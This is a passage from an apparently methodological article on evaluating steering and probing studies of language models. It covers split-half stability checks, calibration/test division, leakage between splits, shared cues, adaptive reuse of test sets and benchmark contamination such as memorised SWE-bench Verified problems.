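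However, rewording the items could change the list of connections almost completely. For verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the sentence templates fell into two groups whose lists had almost no connections in common. Adding a thousand sentences from one group would make that group's list more stable, but the list still wouldn't apply to the other group.

For image models, *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) found that lists of connections became steadily more stable as the dataset grew. It also usefully reports the share of repeated searches that include each connection. A connection is stable if it appears in more than 90% of searches and unstable if it appears in fewer than half.

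None of these experiments ranks the neurons behind a behaviour like sycophancy, so a researcher who publishes a list of the top 50 should check its stability directly. The simplest way is a split-half check, which means dividing the calibration items into two random halves, ranking the neurons separately in each half and counting how many appear in both top-50 lists. If the lists share 36 neurons, they contain 64 different neurons in total, so the overlap is 36/64, or 56%, the same as Méloux and colleagues' average. Repeating this over many random divisions is worthwhile because a single one may show a high overlap by chance.

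The overlap between lists should be compared with the overlap expected by chance. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which trains models to concentrate a behaviour in fewer connections, compares its lists from different training seeds with random lists of the same sizes. The median overlaps for its four tasks were between 53% and 83%, which is 45 to 243 times the overlap expected by chance. Two random lists of 50 from 229,376 neurons would share 0.01 neurons on average, so even one shared neuron would exceed this baseline.

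This baseline is too easy to beat, because neurons with very variable scores can reach both lists by chance. A harder baseline reverses the sign of all attributions for a random half of the items, then ranks the neurons by absolute score again. This removes consistent effects but keeps the variable neurons variable. If the two top-50 lists still share 15 neurons, an overlap of 20 with the original attributions isn't impressive.

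Low overlap between the two halves' top-50 lists doesn't always matter, because the neurons ranked 45th and 55th may have nearly equal scores, and swapping them may hardly affect the behaviour. The researcher can check by intervening on the neurons in each list and comparing the results on calibration items that neither ranking used. If both interventions reduce sycophancy equally, the method may work well, but the claim that these particular 50 neurons produce the behaviour is weak.

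A split-half check also works for directions. If directions from the two halves have a cosine of $r$, the direction from all the calibration items has an expected cosine of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2r}{1+r}}$$

with the true one. A split-half cosine of 0.80 therefore means about 0.94 for the full direction. The halves can't share items. *Does a Shared Temperature Imply a Shared Angular Scale* proves that an item agrees too well with an average that includes it, and with 50 items and a $T$ of 25, this would exaggerate the agreement by half.

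### Including the calibration items in the interval

An interval computed from the test split treats the direction as fixed, so it describes how well that direction works on new questions. This is the right information for someone who plans to use that direction. Papers usually make the broader claim that the method of fitting directions works, but another researcher who follows the method will use different calibration items and get a different direction.

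Let $s$ be the standard error from the test items and $\tau$ the standard deviation of the true effects of directions fitted on different calibration sets. The standard error for the method, based on one fitted direction, is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{method}} = \sqrt{s^2 + \tau^2}.$$

Suppose steering reduces sycophancy by 10 points, with $s$ equal to 2 points. The usual 95% interval is about 6 to 14 points. If $\tau$ is 3 points, the interval for the method is about 3 to 17 points. Adding test items would reduce $s$ but not $\tau$. Li and colleagues found a standard deviation of five points between random seeds, which suggests that $\tau$ can be large, although some of that variation may have come from randomness in other steps.

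Jin and colleagues give an example of the narrower kind of interval. They resampled the test concepts 10,000 times and kept each trained network fixed. One of their comparisons varies the number of steps in which the network moves the activations. Four steps scored 0.981, lower than three (1.015) or five (1.011). There's no obvious reason for four to be worse than both, so part of the difference may be luck in training, which resampling the concepts can't measure.

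In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) tested whether steering damages a model's mathematical ability more when its weights are stored in 8 or 4 bits each instead of 16. They included the variation from fitting by repeating the experiment five times for each model, with new pairs for computing the direction and new test items each time. In each run, they used the same pairs for all three versions of the model and compared the loss of accuracy in the compressed versions with the loss in the uncompressed one.

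This gives five estimates, each with its own sampling variance $v_r$ from the test items. If the estimates vary more than these variances can explain, the excess is the between-run variance $\tau^2$. Each run has a weight of $w_r = 1/(v_r + \tau^2)$ in the average, and the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\max(q, 1)}{\sum_r w_r}}.$$

The number $q$ compares the observed variation between runs with the variation that $v_r$ and $\tau^2$ together predict. Requiring $q$ to be at least 1 stops the interval from shrinking when the five runs happen to agree unusually well. Bhandari and Wade also use a $t$ distribution with four degrees of freedom, because there are only five runs. For a 95% interval, they therefore multiply the standard error by 2.78 instead of 1.96.

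The intervals are wide. For Llama-3.1-8B with 8-bit weights, steering towards positive or negative sentiment lowered accuracy by 1.2 points more than it did in the uncompressed model, with a 90% interval from −3.9 to 6.3. Bhandari and Wade had decided beforehand to treat a difference within three points as equivalence, but all six comparisons for individual models were inconclusive. That seems a fair conclusion from five runs of about 200 mathematics questions.

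Five runs also give only a rough estimate of $\tau$. Even if the runs had no test error, the true value could plausibly be 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. Twenty runs would be much better. A researcher with one calibration split can approximate them by resampling its items with replacement, refitting the direction each time and running every version on the test split. Refitting on random 80% portions of the items is a good substitute only if the researcher corrects for the overlap, because two such portions share about 80% of their items and their directions will look too similar.

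### Dividing a fixed pool

For the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, assuming that $T$ is 25 and every question is eligible, three possible divisions between calibration and test compare as follows:

| Calibration / test items | Cosine with the true direction | Margin for a rate of 50% | Minimum detectable effect if 20% of items change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 654 / 163 (80/20) | 0.98 | 7.7 points | 9.8 points |
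| 408 / 409 (50/50) | 0.97 | 4.8 points | 6.2 points |
| 163 / 654 (20/80) | 0.93 | 3.8 points | 4.9 points |

Moving from an 80/20 to a 50/50 split lowers the cosine by only 0.01 but cuts the margin by more than a third. If the researcher scales the direction to a fixed length and its effect is proportional to the cosine, the fitted direction is slightly weaker than a perfect one. Where a perfect direction would reduce sycophancy by 10 points, the fitted direction would reduce it by 9.8 points with the 80/20 split and 9.7 with the 50/50 split. The 80/20 test would detect that reduction about 80% of the time, and the 50/50 test about 99% of the time.

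With these assumptions, it's possible to calculate the division that makes a real effect easiest to detect. For a pool of $N$ items, the best number of calibration items is

$$\sqrt{T^2 + TN} - T.$$

For 817 questions and a $T$ of 25, this is only about 120. If the items differ ten times as much, so that $T$ is 250, it rises to about 270. It never exceeds half the pool, which is well below the 70–80% suggested for tuning in the official guidance described earlier.

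I would not take the figure of 120 literally.

The formula includes only the error in the direction, but the researcher also needs calibration items to choose a layer and a strength, or to rank attention heads. It also assumes that noise only weakens the steering, whereas Bas and Novak's results suggest that noise may limit how strongly a researcher can steer the model. An even split is safer for a study whose main result is a rate.

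The case for an even split is stronger still when few questions are eligible. If the model first answers 35% of the 817 questions correctly, 286 items remain. An 80/20 split leaves 57 of them for the test, which gives a margin of error of 13 points at a rate of 50%. An even split leaves 143 and reduces the margin to 8.2 points, but it lowers the expected cosine from 0.95 to 0.92.

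## What happens when calibration and test items are not independent

An even split leaves more items for the test, but they help only if they are new to the intervention, and sometimes they aren't. A dataset may contain the same question in two slightly different wordings, with one in each split. A researcher may make several rows from one question, such as a version with the user's objection and a version without it, and then divide the rows instead of the questions. Someone may change a setting after looking at the test results. The two splits may also share a cue even if they have no questions in common. For example, correct answers may tend to be shorter in both, so a method can score well without capturing the behaviour.

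### Rows from the same source

*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) measured the effect of shared sources by splitting one dataset in two ways. The dataset consists of questions about scientists, and the task was to detect a language model's wrong answers. One split kept all questions about a person in the same part. The other divided the questions at random, so a scientist could appear on both sides even though no question did. The AUROC scores were:

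| Model | Small neural network, split by person | Small neural network, random split | Perturbation method, split by person | Perturbation method, random split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.765 | 0.904 | 0.908 | 0.917 |
| Mistral | 0.681 | 0.867 | 0.824 | 0.846 |
| Qwen | 0.713 | 0.863 | 0.861 | 0.887 |

The random split raised the neural network's score by 0.14 to 0.19, probably because the network learned which scientists each model answers questions about accurately. It raised the other method's score by less than 0.03. On Mistral, the network scores higher than the other method under the random split but clearly lower when the questions are split by person. Leakage can therefore change the ranking of methods as well as their scores.

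Dependence between calibration and test items doesn't always change the results much. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) trained probes to detect corrupted reasoning, then repeated the test with all variants of a problem on the same side of the split. The scores for five models changed by no more than 0.003. Detection was nearly perfect under both splits, so the probes had little to gain from memorising individual problems.

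These experiments tested classifiers, which have many adjustable weights. A steering direction made from a difference of means is less exposed to this problem, because each item contributes only a small share of the average. In the earlier example with a $T$ of 25, including a test item among 50 calibration items exaggerated its agreement with the direction by 50%. With 408 calibration items, the excess is only 6%. Clusters of similar items increase it. If ten of the 408 shared all of the test item's peculiarities, the excess would be about 61%.

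### How leakage can lower a score

*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) studies models breaking a biography into separate claims. If the biography gives a wrong year, the model sometimes writes the year it remembers instead. Yen wanted to know whether a probe trained on a simpler conflict between text and memory would also detect this one.

The training data came from NQ-Swap, which takes a question and a passage containing the answer, then replaces the answer in the passage with another of the same type. Each example gives two rows, one where the passage conflicts with the model's memory and one where it doesn't. Yen collected 852 activations from these pairs at each layer of Qwen2.5-7B and at first split the rows at random. Held-out accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. When Yen instead split the data by example, keeping both rows of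 each example in the same split, accuracy at that layer was 0.56.

The two versions share a question and most of a passage, so their activations are nearly the same, but their labels are opposite. The model has 3,584 coordinates per layer, more than four for every row, so the probe can easily memorise the peculiarities of each question. Suppose the training set contains one version of a question about a river, labelled "conflict". The probe learns to label similar activations "conflict". When it is tested on the other version, it gives the same label, which is wrong.

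Leakage usually raises a score because related items tend to have the same label. If a model gets one question about an obscure scientist wrong, it will probably get the next one wrong too, so memorising the scientist from the calibration items improves the test score. When related items have opposite labels, memorising lowers the score.

Both effects appear in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026), which corrected two earlier versions of the same paper. Kirin trained probes on activations from the model Ouro to tell which of two replies a person had preferred. Ouro is "looped", meaning that it runs the same layers several times for each token.

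One probe read the difference between the two replies' activations. Each pair gave two rows, the difference and the same difference with its sign reversed. This probe's score simply changes sign when its input does, so getting one row right guarantees getting the other right. Splitting by row put many of these mirror images on opposite sides, and the probe scored 84.5%. With whole pairs kept together, it scored 61.5%. (The corrected version also used more data and made sure to keep the end of each conversation, so the split may not account for the entire difference.)

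The other probe labelled each reply separately as preferred or rejected. For 74% of the test replies, the training set contained the other reply from the same pair, with the opposite label. The probe scored 21.75% before the correction and 54.9% after it. If it was right on about 55% of the test replies without a partner in training, it must have been wrong on about 90% of those with one.

The main theoretical claim in the first version of the paper was that the model stores preference as a comparison between replies. The evidence was a gap between the two probes, which the leak had produced. After the split was corrected and both probes ranked the same pairs, the gap was 0.7 points, which could easily be chance.

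A score well below chance is therefore a reason to check the split before looking for an explanation in the model. Opposite-label twins are one possible cause. *The Same Analysis Approach* (2017) gives an example of another, which involves no learning about the items. Five items are labelled "yes" and five "no". Each is held out in turn, and the prediction is always the more common label among the other nine. When a "yes" is held out, four "yes" and five "no" labels remain, so the prediction is "no". The reverse happens when a "no" is held out, so the accuracy is 0%.

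### Choosing a layer from leaked scores

A leak that lowers accuracy to 0.244 is easy to notice, but one that lowers it from 0.85 to 0.75 could go unnoticed and still affect which layer the researcher chooses. How much accuracy a layer loses depends on how strongly its activations identify individual questions, which has little to do with how well it represents the conflict. Two layers that would score the same on new questions can therefore score differently under a leaky split, and the researcher then picks the one whose score memorising lowered least.

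Yen's original procedure, with the row-level split, chose layer 20. At that layer the probe was poor at the task Yen cared about, telling claims with the remembered year from claims that copied the altered one. Its AUROC was 0.63, well within the range for random directions, compared with 0.98 at layer 28.

Layer 20 would probably have been chosen even without the leak. Over 20 divisions by example, accuracy on NQ-Swap averaged 0.88 at layer 20, about the best of any layer, and 0.82 at layer 28. The more basic problem was that accuracy on NQ-Swap is a poor guide to how well a probe works on biographies. A clean split removes the leak's effect on the layer scores, but those scores can still measure performance on the wrong task.

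### Cues that both splits share

Keeping related items in the same split doesn't remove a cue that runs through the whole dataset. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six features of an answer's wording, including its length and its numbers of negations and hedging words, without giving it the question. On HaluEval QA, a collection of correct and hallucinated answers, it reached an AUC of 0.973. The hallucinated answers averaged 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3, so word count alone is nearly enough to tell them apart.

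On the two-answer version of TruthfulQA, which has 790 questions, the classifier's AUC was 0.715 and its accuracy was 68.9%. Negation was the most useful cue. Namjoo and colleagues kept both answers to a question in the same part of every split, so the classifier couldn't have memorised test questions. It learned from the training questions that true answers contain more negations, and this was also true of the test questions. A random split makes this almost certain because it is meant to make the two parts alike. A direction fitted on these answers could represent negation as well as truth, and both would raise its held-out score. The answer letters in Gao and colleagues' experiment caused the same kind of problem.

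Reversing a cue can show whether a classifier relies on it. Namjoo and colleagues wrote 131 new questions whose false answers had the wording typical of true ones. A classifier trained on Llama-3.2-3B's activations for TruthfulQA answers picked the true answer for 26.7% of these questions, compared with 63.4% of 131 other questions with naturally worded answers.

They also made a cleaned subset of TruthfulQA. Their program repeatedly removes the question whose two answers most strengthen the cues, refits the classifier, and stops when the AUC falls to 0.53. It then puts back any question that doesn't push the AUC above that limit. This leaves 476 questions with an AUC of 0.528. Because the program selected the questions to get below 0.53, this figure is weak evidence about cues outside the six features.

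Training on the cleaned subset raised the Llama classifier's accuracy on the reversed questions to 45.0%, and five of the nine classifiers tested improved significantly. But 45.0% is still below chance, so either the classifier had found other cues or some of the original ones remained. Cleaning also cuts the number of questions from 790 to 476, which raises the margin of error for a rate of 50% from 3.5 to 4.5 points. Some of the discarded questions were probably good, because the right response to a popular misconception is often a denial.

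Test items from another source can reveal that a classifier relies on a cue specific to its training data, which no random split of that data would reveal. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) trained a classifier to diagnose pneumonia from properties of the data files alone. Its balanced accuracy was 0.992 in cross-validation within the training pool and 0.496, or chance, on the official test split. The training files for the two diagnoses had been stored or processed differently, and the test files didn't have this difference. Someone who pooled all the files and split them at random could have mistaken the classifier for an excellent diagnostic tool.

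The test format can also contain a cue to the correct answer. Besides the probes, Kirin's first version trained a small network to compare two replies. The network saw the replies in random order during training, but in the test the preferred reply always came first. In a rerun of that test it scored 94.9%, but only 19.2% with the order reversed. For about three-quarters of the pairs, it favoured whichever reply came first. When Kirin scored every pair in both orders and averaged the two scores, the accuracy was 64.7%.

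The fixed order also distorted the choice of stopping point. In the original test, accuracy seemed to peak at 95.2% after the second of five passes through the training data and then fall to 62.4%. When the test was scored in both orders, accuracy stayed between 63.7% and 65.3% throughout. A multiple-choice sycophancy test likewise needs to be scored with the correct answer in every position.

### A calibration split with a gap

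A random split can also leave a category of items out of the calibration set. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, asked three language models to mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. They randomly split each university's assignments, using 20% for calibration and 80% for testing. By chance, all five Cambridge assignments with Third-class marks (40 to 49 out of 100) went into the test set.

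The chance of all five landing in the test set was about 32%, since Cambridge had 27 assignments in the calibration set and 106 in the test set. The averages and spreads of the two sets matched closely, so comparing them wouldn't have revealed the gap.

Corsi and colleagues used the calibration set to choose prompts, correct bias and supply the grade frequencies shown to the models in their prompts. The Cambridge calibration set contained no Third-class assignments. Across the three universities, the models gave assignments with human marks below 50 an average of 11.6 points more than the human markers did. The lack of Cambridge Thirds can't be the main reason, since the models pulled marks towards the middle at every university. But it left Corsi and colleagues with no Cambridge examples they could use to notice or correct the error at the low end of the scale.

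Unlike leakage, a calibration split with no questions from some category doesn't bias the final rate, though it may make the intervention worse than it needed to be. Small calibration splits are more likely to have such gaps. For example, a random 20% calibration split will entirely miss a TruthfulQA category of eight questions about 17% of the time, and a 50% split will miss it less than 1% of the time.

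### Safeguards and what they cost

Stratifying prevents most gaps in the calibration set, but it can't add examples of a rare class. A stratified 20% split would have put only one of Cambridge's five Third-class assignments into the calibration set, which is hardly enough to correct a bias.

Splitting by group keeps related rows on the same side if the group labels are right. Kirin recommends counting the groups that appear on both sides and requiring the count to be zero. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, another study of the same family of models, Kirin (2026) found 195 mathematics items with clashing identifiers, which came from row numbers that repeated across subjects. A probe that ranked candidate answers had picked the best one 66.9% of the time on a split where these identifiers appeared on both sides, and 62.7% on a split without them. Some of the drop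 may come from the change in items. Searching for similar text across the two splits is a useful second check because it doesn't rely on identifiers.

Grouping and stratifying can conflict when there are few groups. In *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy*, Lee (2026) tested an agent that answers business questions from a database and should ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous. Lee wrote 400 tasks from templates and split them into 240 for development, 80 for validation and 80 for testing, keeping each family of templates within one split. All 16 ambiguous test tasks came from two families, neither of which exercised the agent's main method for handling ambiguity.

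The test's tasks came from only ten families. The agent beat a larger model by 23.7 points, with a 95% interval from 11.2 to 37.5 if the tasks are independent. Resampling whole families, which accounts for clustering as Miller's standard error does, widened the interval to between −12.5 and 56.2. Ten families are too few to make the wider interval reliable, but the first interval is clearly too narrow.

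Fixing the random seed and saving the list of test items before fitting anything takes almost no effort, and it prevents a researcher from trying several splits and keeping the one with the best result. Suppose an intervention changes the outcome on a fifth of 817 items, equally often in each direction, so it has no net effect. If a researcher drew ten random test sets of 163 items from the 817, the best of the ten would show an improvement of nearly five percentage points on average. The saved list matters more than the seed, because the same seed can give a different split if the order of items in the file changes.

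The strictest safeguard is to run the test once. Lee wrote down the metrics, the two main comparisons and the rule for claiming an improvement, recorded file hashes, and then ran each of six systems once on the 80 test tasks. Lee had used the validation tasks seven times. One optional component, which withheld doubtful answers or passed hard questions to a larger model, raised the agent's success rate from 72.5% to 73.8% on the validation tasks but lowered it from 56.2% to 53.7% on the test tasks. Lee reported this as a negative result and didn't adjust the component and try again.

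With 80 tasks, the gain on validation was one task and the loss on the test was two, so neither is good evidence about the component. The agent's overall score fell by 20 points from validation to test, but this is also weaker evidence of overfitting than it looks. The larger model, which Lee prompted directly, fell by 17.5 points, so the test tasks were probably harder.

Running the test only once doesn't help if the developer has already seen the questions. Before the run, Lee found five phrases in the agent's hand-written list of synonyms that matched all 16 ambiguous test tasks and no development or validation question. They could only have come from the test questions. Lee deleted them and disclosed the problem, but points out that knowledge of the test may also have influenced other design decisions, which deleting the phrases can't undo.

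The rule's main drawback is that it makes design mistakes permanent. Lee compared the agent with a larger model that had none of its rules and checks, so the comparison can't separate their effect from that of model size. Lee left testing the larger model with the same rules for future work because the test split had already been used. That seems stricter than necessary, because the bias comes from changing a system in response to its test results. A control that nobody had adjusted that way would still be informative if Lee labelled it as a later addition. Software bugs are a more ordinary danger, and a trial run of the whole scoring procedure on calibration items would catch many of them before the test.

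## Reusing official validation and test releases

Many researchers use the validation and test splits published with a dataset instead of dividing the questions themselves, so both splits exist before anyone fits a direction. However, the dataset's makers chose the split sizes for another purpose, and the model may have seen the items during training.

### Three ways to use a release

If a dataset has separate validation and test releases with public answers, a researcher can fit the direction on the validation release and report rates on the test release. AQuA, a collection of about 100,000 multiple-choice algebra problems, allows this. Its validation and test releases hold about 250 problems each, according to *Measuring and Improving BERT's Mathematical Abilities by Predicting the Order of Reasoning* (2021). SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative, has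 872 development items and 1,821 test items. Using the SST-2 releases as calibration and test splits puts about two thirds of the items in the test split, which suits a study whose main result is a rate.

Some dataset makers withhold the test answers so that nobody can tune on them, and researchers then report final rates on the validation release. MMMU, a set of university-level questions about images, came out with public answers for its 900 validation questions but not for its 10,500 test questions. A scoring server that returns only an overall score doesn't help in a sycophancy study, because researchers need to know whether the model's first answer to each question was right. They could still measure a refusal rate on such a test release, since that doesn't require the answers. Test labels can also be available in one copy of a dataset but not another. The original SST-2 release includes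 them, while the version in the GLUE benchmark leaves them out.

The remaining option is to split a single release in two. This is necessary for TruthfulQA, because its 817 questions come as one set. Researchers sometimes also split an official test release when the model has already trained on everything else.

Naming a release doesn't fully identify the items a study used. *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (2017), which introduced AQuA, reports 250 test problems, but *'John ate 5 apples' != 'John ate some apples'* (2022) lists 254 AQuA problems for validation and 220 for testing. The second paper filtered the training problems and may have filtered the test problems too. A study that uses an official release should therefore publish the identifiers of its items.

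### What reuse gains

A researcher who uses the official test release can't try several random splits and keep the best one. In the earlier example of an intervention with no net effect, the best of ten random test sets of 163 items showed an improvement of nearly five points. But the researcher still chooses the dataset, the prompts and the wording of the user's objection.

Reusing official splits also makes results from different papers easier to compare. If two groups test their interventions on the same model and items and both publish item-level results, anyone can calculate a paired difference between the interventions. With two random splits, most of the test items would differ and the margin of error would usually be larger. The prompts and scoring also have to match, as the nine-point change in the TruthfulQA baseline showed.

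Public item lists also let outsiders check for leaks without asking the original researchers for their files, either by comparing the calibration and test items for similar text or by checking whether a problem appears in a model's training data.

### Small releases, near-copies and wrong answers

AQuA's test release has 250 problems, which was enough for its original purpose. The 2017 model answered 36.4% of them correctly, compared with 20% for random guessing, and the margin of error was about six points. A steering study needs a larger test set because only the problems a model first answers correctly are eligible. If a current model answers 70% correctly, 175 problems are eligible, and the margin of error for a sycophancy rate of 50% is 7.4 points. Researchers could add some of AQuA's 100,000 training problems, but developers are more likely to have trained on those.

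An official split can also put near-duplicate items in different releases. AQuA's makers started with 34,202 exam-style problems, then showed crowdworkers five at a time and asked them to pick one and write a similar problem. This added 70,318 problems, some of which barely differ from the originals. *Calc-X and Calcformers* (2023) found near-duplicates in the training release for around 30% of the test problems and 25% of the validation problems, so any model trained on that release has been trained on versions of about 75 test problems. The validation and test releases may also contain versions of the same problem, so it's worth checking them for near-duplicates before using them as calibration and test splits.

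Reusing a release also means keeping its wrong answers. *MathQA* (2019) reports that AQuA contains problems with incorrect solutions and problems that can be solved only by trying every possibility.

The effect of wrong published answers on a behavioural rate depends on the rate's denominator. Suppose 5% of the published answers are wrong. A model gives the published answer to 60% of the sound problems but to only 10% of the faulty ones, since it rarely makes the same mistake as the answer key. Faulty problems then make up about 1% of the items the model "first answered correctly" and about 11% of those it "first answered incorrectly". They therefore have fairly little effect on a rate for dropping correct answers, but a rate for accepting a user's correction could include many cases where the model was right to begin with. A model that has memorised the answer key would be an exception,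 because it would also give the published answer to the faulty problems.

### Test sets that researchers rebuilt

Many teams may already have chosen their models by scores on a popular release. The standard way to measure how much this inflated the scores is to make a new test set by the same process. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collecting 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet's validation release. They drew the images from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions.

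All the models scored lower on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But their ranking hardly changed. The top CIFAR-10 model stayed first, and the top ImageNet model fell to third.

Recht and colleagues divide the change in a model's error rate $L$ into three parts. If $S$ and $S'$ are the old and new test sets, and $D$ and $D'$ are the populations they come from, then

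$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'}).$$

The term $L_S - L_D$ includes any overfitting from repeated tuning on the old test set. The term $L_D - L_{D'}$ is the difference in difficulty between the two populations. The term $L_{D'} - L_{S'}$ is sampling error in the new test, which is at most about one point for 10,000 images.

If tuning had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, because their developers had the most earlier results to learn from. In general they lost the least. On CIFAR-10, the new accuracy was approximately

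$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.69 \times \text{acc}_{\text{old}} - 72.7\%,$$

so a model with 90% on the old test would score about 79% on the new one, and a model with 95% would score about 88%. On ImageNet the slope was 1.11.

Harder images could produce this pattern without any overfitting. Recht and colleagues describe a simple model in which each classifier has a skill $s$ and the difficulty of the images follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The classifier's accuracy is

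$$\Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ converts a position on the standard bell curve into a probability. If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, every classifier moves the same distance along the curve.

The CIFAR-10 results fit this very well. The best classifier fell from 98.4% to 95.5% and a much weaker one from 85.6% to 73.1%, and both drops correspond to a move of 0.45. The better classifier lost fewer points because the curve is nearly flat close to 100%. On ImageNet, the move was 0.31 for the 2012 classifier AlexNet and 0.36 for the highest-scoring one. Even if overfitting explained all of that difference, it would have inflated the best score by only about 1.5 points more than AlexNet's.

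In a second experiment, Recht and colleagues asked crowdworkers which images showed a given object and made three test sets that differed in how many workers had to select an image. The labels were correct in all three, but average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set for one and 2.1 points higher for another. The choice of images can therefore easily change a test set's difficulty, and could alone account for the drop.

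They couldn't rule out overfitting that lowers every model's new score by the same amount. Such overfitting would matter little for a ranking, but it would distort a comparison between a tuned intervention and an untuned model.

### How bad could repeated use be?

In theory, repeated use of a test set can do far more damage. If someone fixes $k$ models in advance and measures them all on $n$ items, the largest error among the $k$ scores is of the order of $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$. If each new model can depend on the earlier scores, the error can reach the order of $\sqrt{k/n}$. Ignoring constants, with 100 models and 1,000 items the error is about 7 percentage points in the first case and 32 in the second.

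Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, used random data to show how reusing held-out examples can inflate scores. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. They kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, by at least one standard error in each. About 500 attributes pass this check by chance. A classifier that combined 500 of them scored over 63% on the held-out examples.

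Each attribute's average correlation with the held-out labels is only about 0.015, but the selection makes all these small errors favourable, so they add up. A researcher who kept only the attention heads that reduced sycophancy on both the calibration and test splits would make the same mistake.

Dwork and colleagues also designed a program, Thresholdout, that allows repeated use. The researcher submits an analysis, and the program compares its result on the training data with its result on the held-out data. If the two are close, the program returns only the training result, which reveals very little about the held-out items. Otherwise it returns the held-out result with random noise added. To answer $m$ questions to within $\tau$, with probability $1-\beta$, while allowing for up to $B$ cases of overfitting, the program needs a number of held-out items of the order of

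$$\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau^2}\,\min\left\{B,\ \sqrt{B\,\ln\bigl(\ln(m/\beta)/\tau\bigr)}\right\}.$$

The required number of held-out items grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, so in principle you can ask an enormous number of them, but the constants are large. With the settings in the proof, answering 20 questions to within five points at 95% confidence takes about 4.5 million held-out items, even with $B = 1$. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings in their experiment and say the proof's settings aren't meant for direct use. For a behavioural study with a thousand questions, keeping a test split that nobody looks at is much more practical.

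### Why image benchmarks lasted

One explanation for the small amount of overfitting on ImageNet is that the models make similar mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet classifiers. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. If two models agree on nearly every item, the choice of items helps or hurts them almost equally, so testing the second adds little chance of getting a high score by luck.

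Their theorem covers $k$ models that someone chose without seeing the test set. Let $\eta$ be a level of agreement and $N_\eta$ the number of representative models needed to match every model at that level. With probability $1-\delta$, and provided $\eta$ isn't too close to 1, no measured error rate is further from the true one than the larger of

$$\varepsilon_1 = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\,\ln\frac{4N_\eta}{\delta}} \quad\text{and}\quad \varepsilon_2 = \sqrt{\frac{32\,(1-\eta)}{n}\,\ln\frac{4k}{\delta}}.$$

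The factor $1-\eta$ shrinks as the models become more alike, but because of the constant 32, this formula improves on the standard bound only when the models agree on more than about 98% of items. Mania and colleagues therefore calculated the ImageNet probabilities numerically. The standard calculation allows researchers to test 257,397 models on the 50,000 validation images with 95% confidence that every score is within one percentage point of its true value. Accounting for the models' similarity roughly quadruples that number.

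A small test set provides far less of this protection. By the standard calculation, 1,000 eligible items with rates near 50% allow only about 30 interventions if every rate has to be within *five* points of the truth, and 250 items don't allow even one. Similarity between models probably raises this limit more here than on ImageNet, because lightly steered copies of one model may agree on well over 85% of items, but the limit is much lower to begin with.

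Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, give a bound that also works when researchers have built on one another's results. They imagine an expert who knew everything about the field when the test set was made but has slept ever since. The description length of a model is the number of bits needed to tell this expert how to reproduce its result. A short description can't carry much information about particular test items. If the measured error rate is $\hat p$ on $N$ items and the description takes $b$ bits, the true error rate is at most the solution $p$ of

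$$p = \hat p + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln 2\; p(1-p)\,\bigl(b + \log_2(C/\delta)\bigr)}{N}},$$

with probability $1-\delta$, where $C$ is the longest description allowed. ResNet-152, a well-known image classifier, had an error rate of 4.49% on ImageNet's validation release, counting an answer as correct if the right label was among the top five guesses. Arora and Zhang estimated its description at 426 bits, which limits the true rate to 7.39%. That assumes the expert already knows the details of AlexNet, whose developers may not have used this test set. Without this assumption, the description takes 729 bits and the limit is 8.49%.

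The same idea is useful for a steering study. Suppose a researcher fits directions on calibration items but picks one of 512 combinations of layer and strength by looking at 1,000 test items. Identifying the choice takes nine bits. At rates near 50%, the true rate could then be up to about seven percentage points worse than the measured one, at 95% confidence. With 250 items, the limit is about 14 points. If the researcher fitted the direction itself on the test items, the bound is useless, because thousands of fitted coordinates have no short description that doesn't refer to those items.

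### Models that have read the test

These explanations are only partly reassuring for language models. The image classifiers were trained on a separate release from the validation images, so information about the validation images reached them mainly through researchers' choices. A language model trained on web text may have been trained directly on the test questions and answers. In that case, Arora and Zhang's expert can't reproduce the model from data that is independent of the test. Similarity between models doesn't help either, since two models may agree because both memorised the same page.

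OpenAI found direct evidence of such exposure in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. Each problem gives the model a bug report from a public software project, and the model passes if its fix satisfies hidden tests. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) describes how OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about the problems for up to 15 turns each. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some problems. Given only a problem's identifier, Gemini gave the username validation rule that the fix introduced and the line numbers of the change.

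OpenAI also audited 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4%), mostly tests that required a detail missing from the problem statement, such as a particular function name. Those 82 make up 16% of the full set, and the share may be higher because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362.

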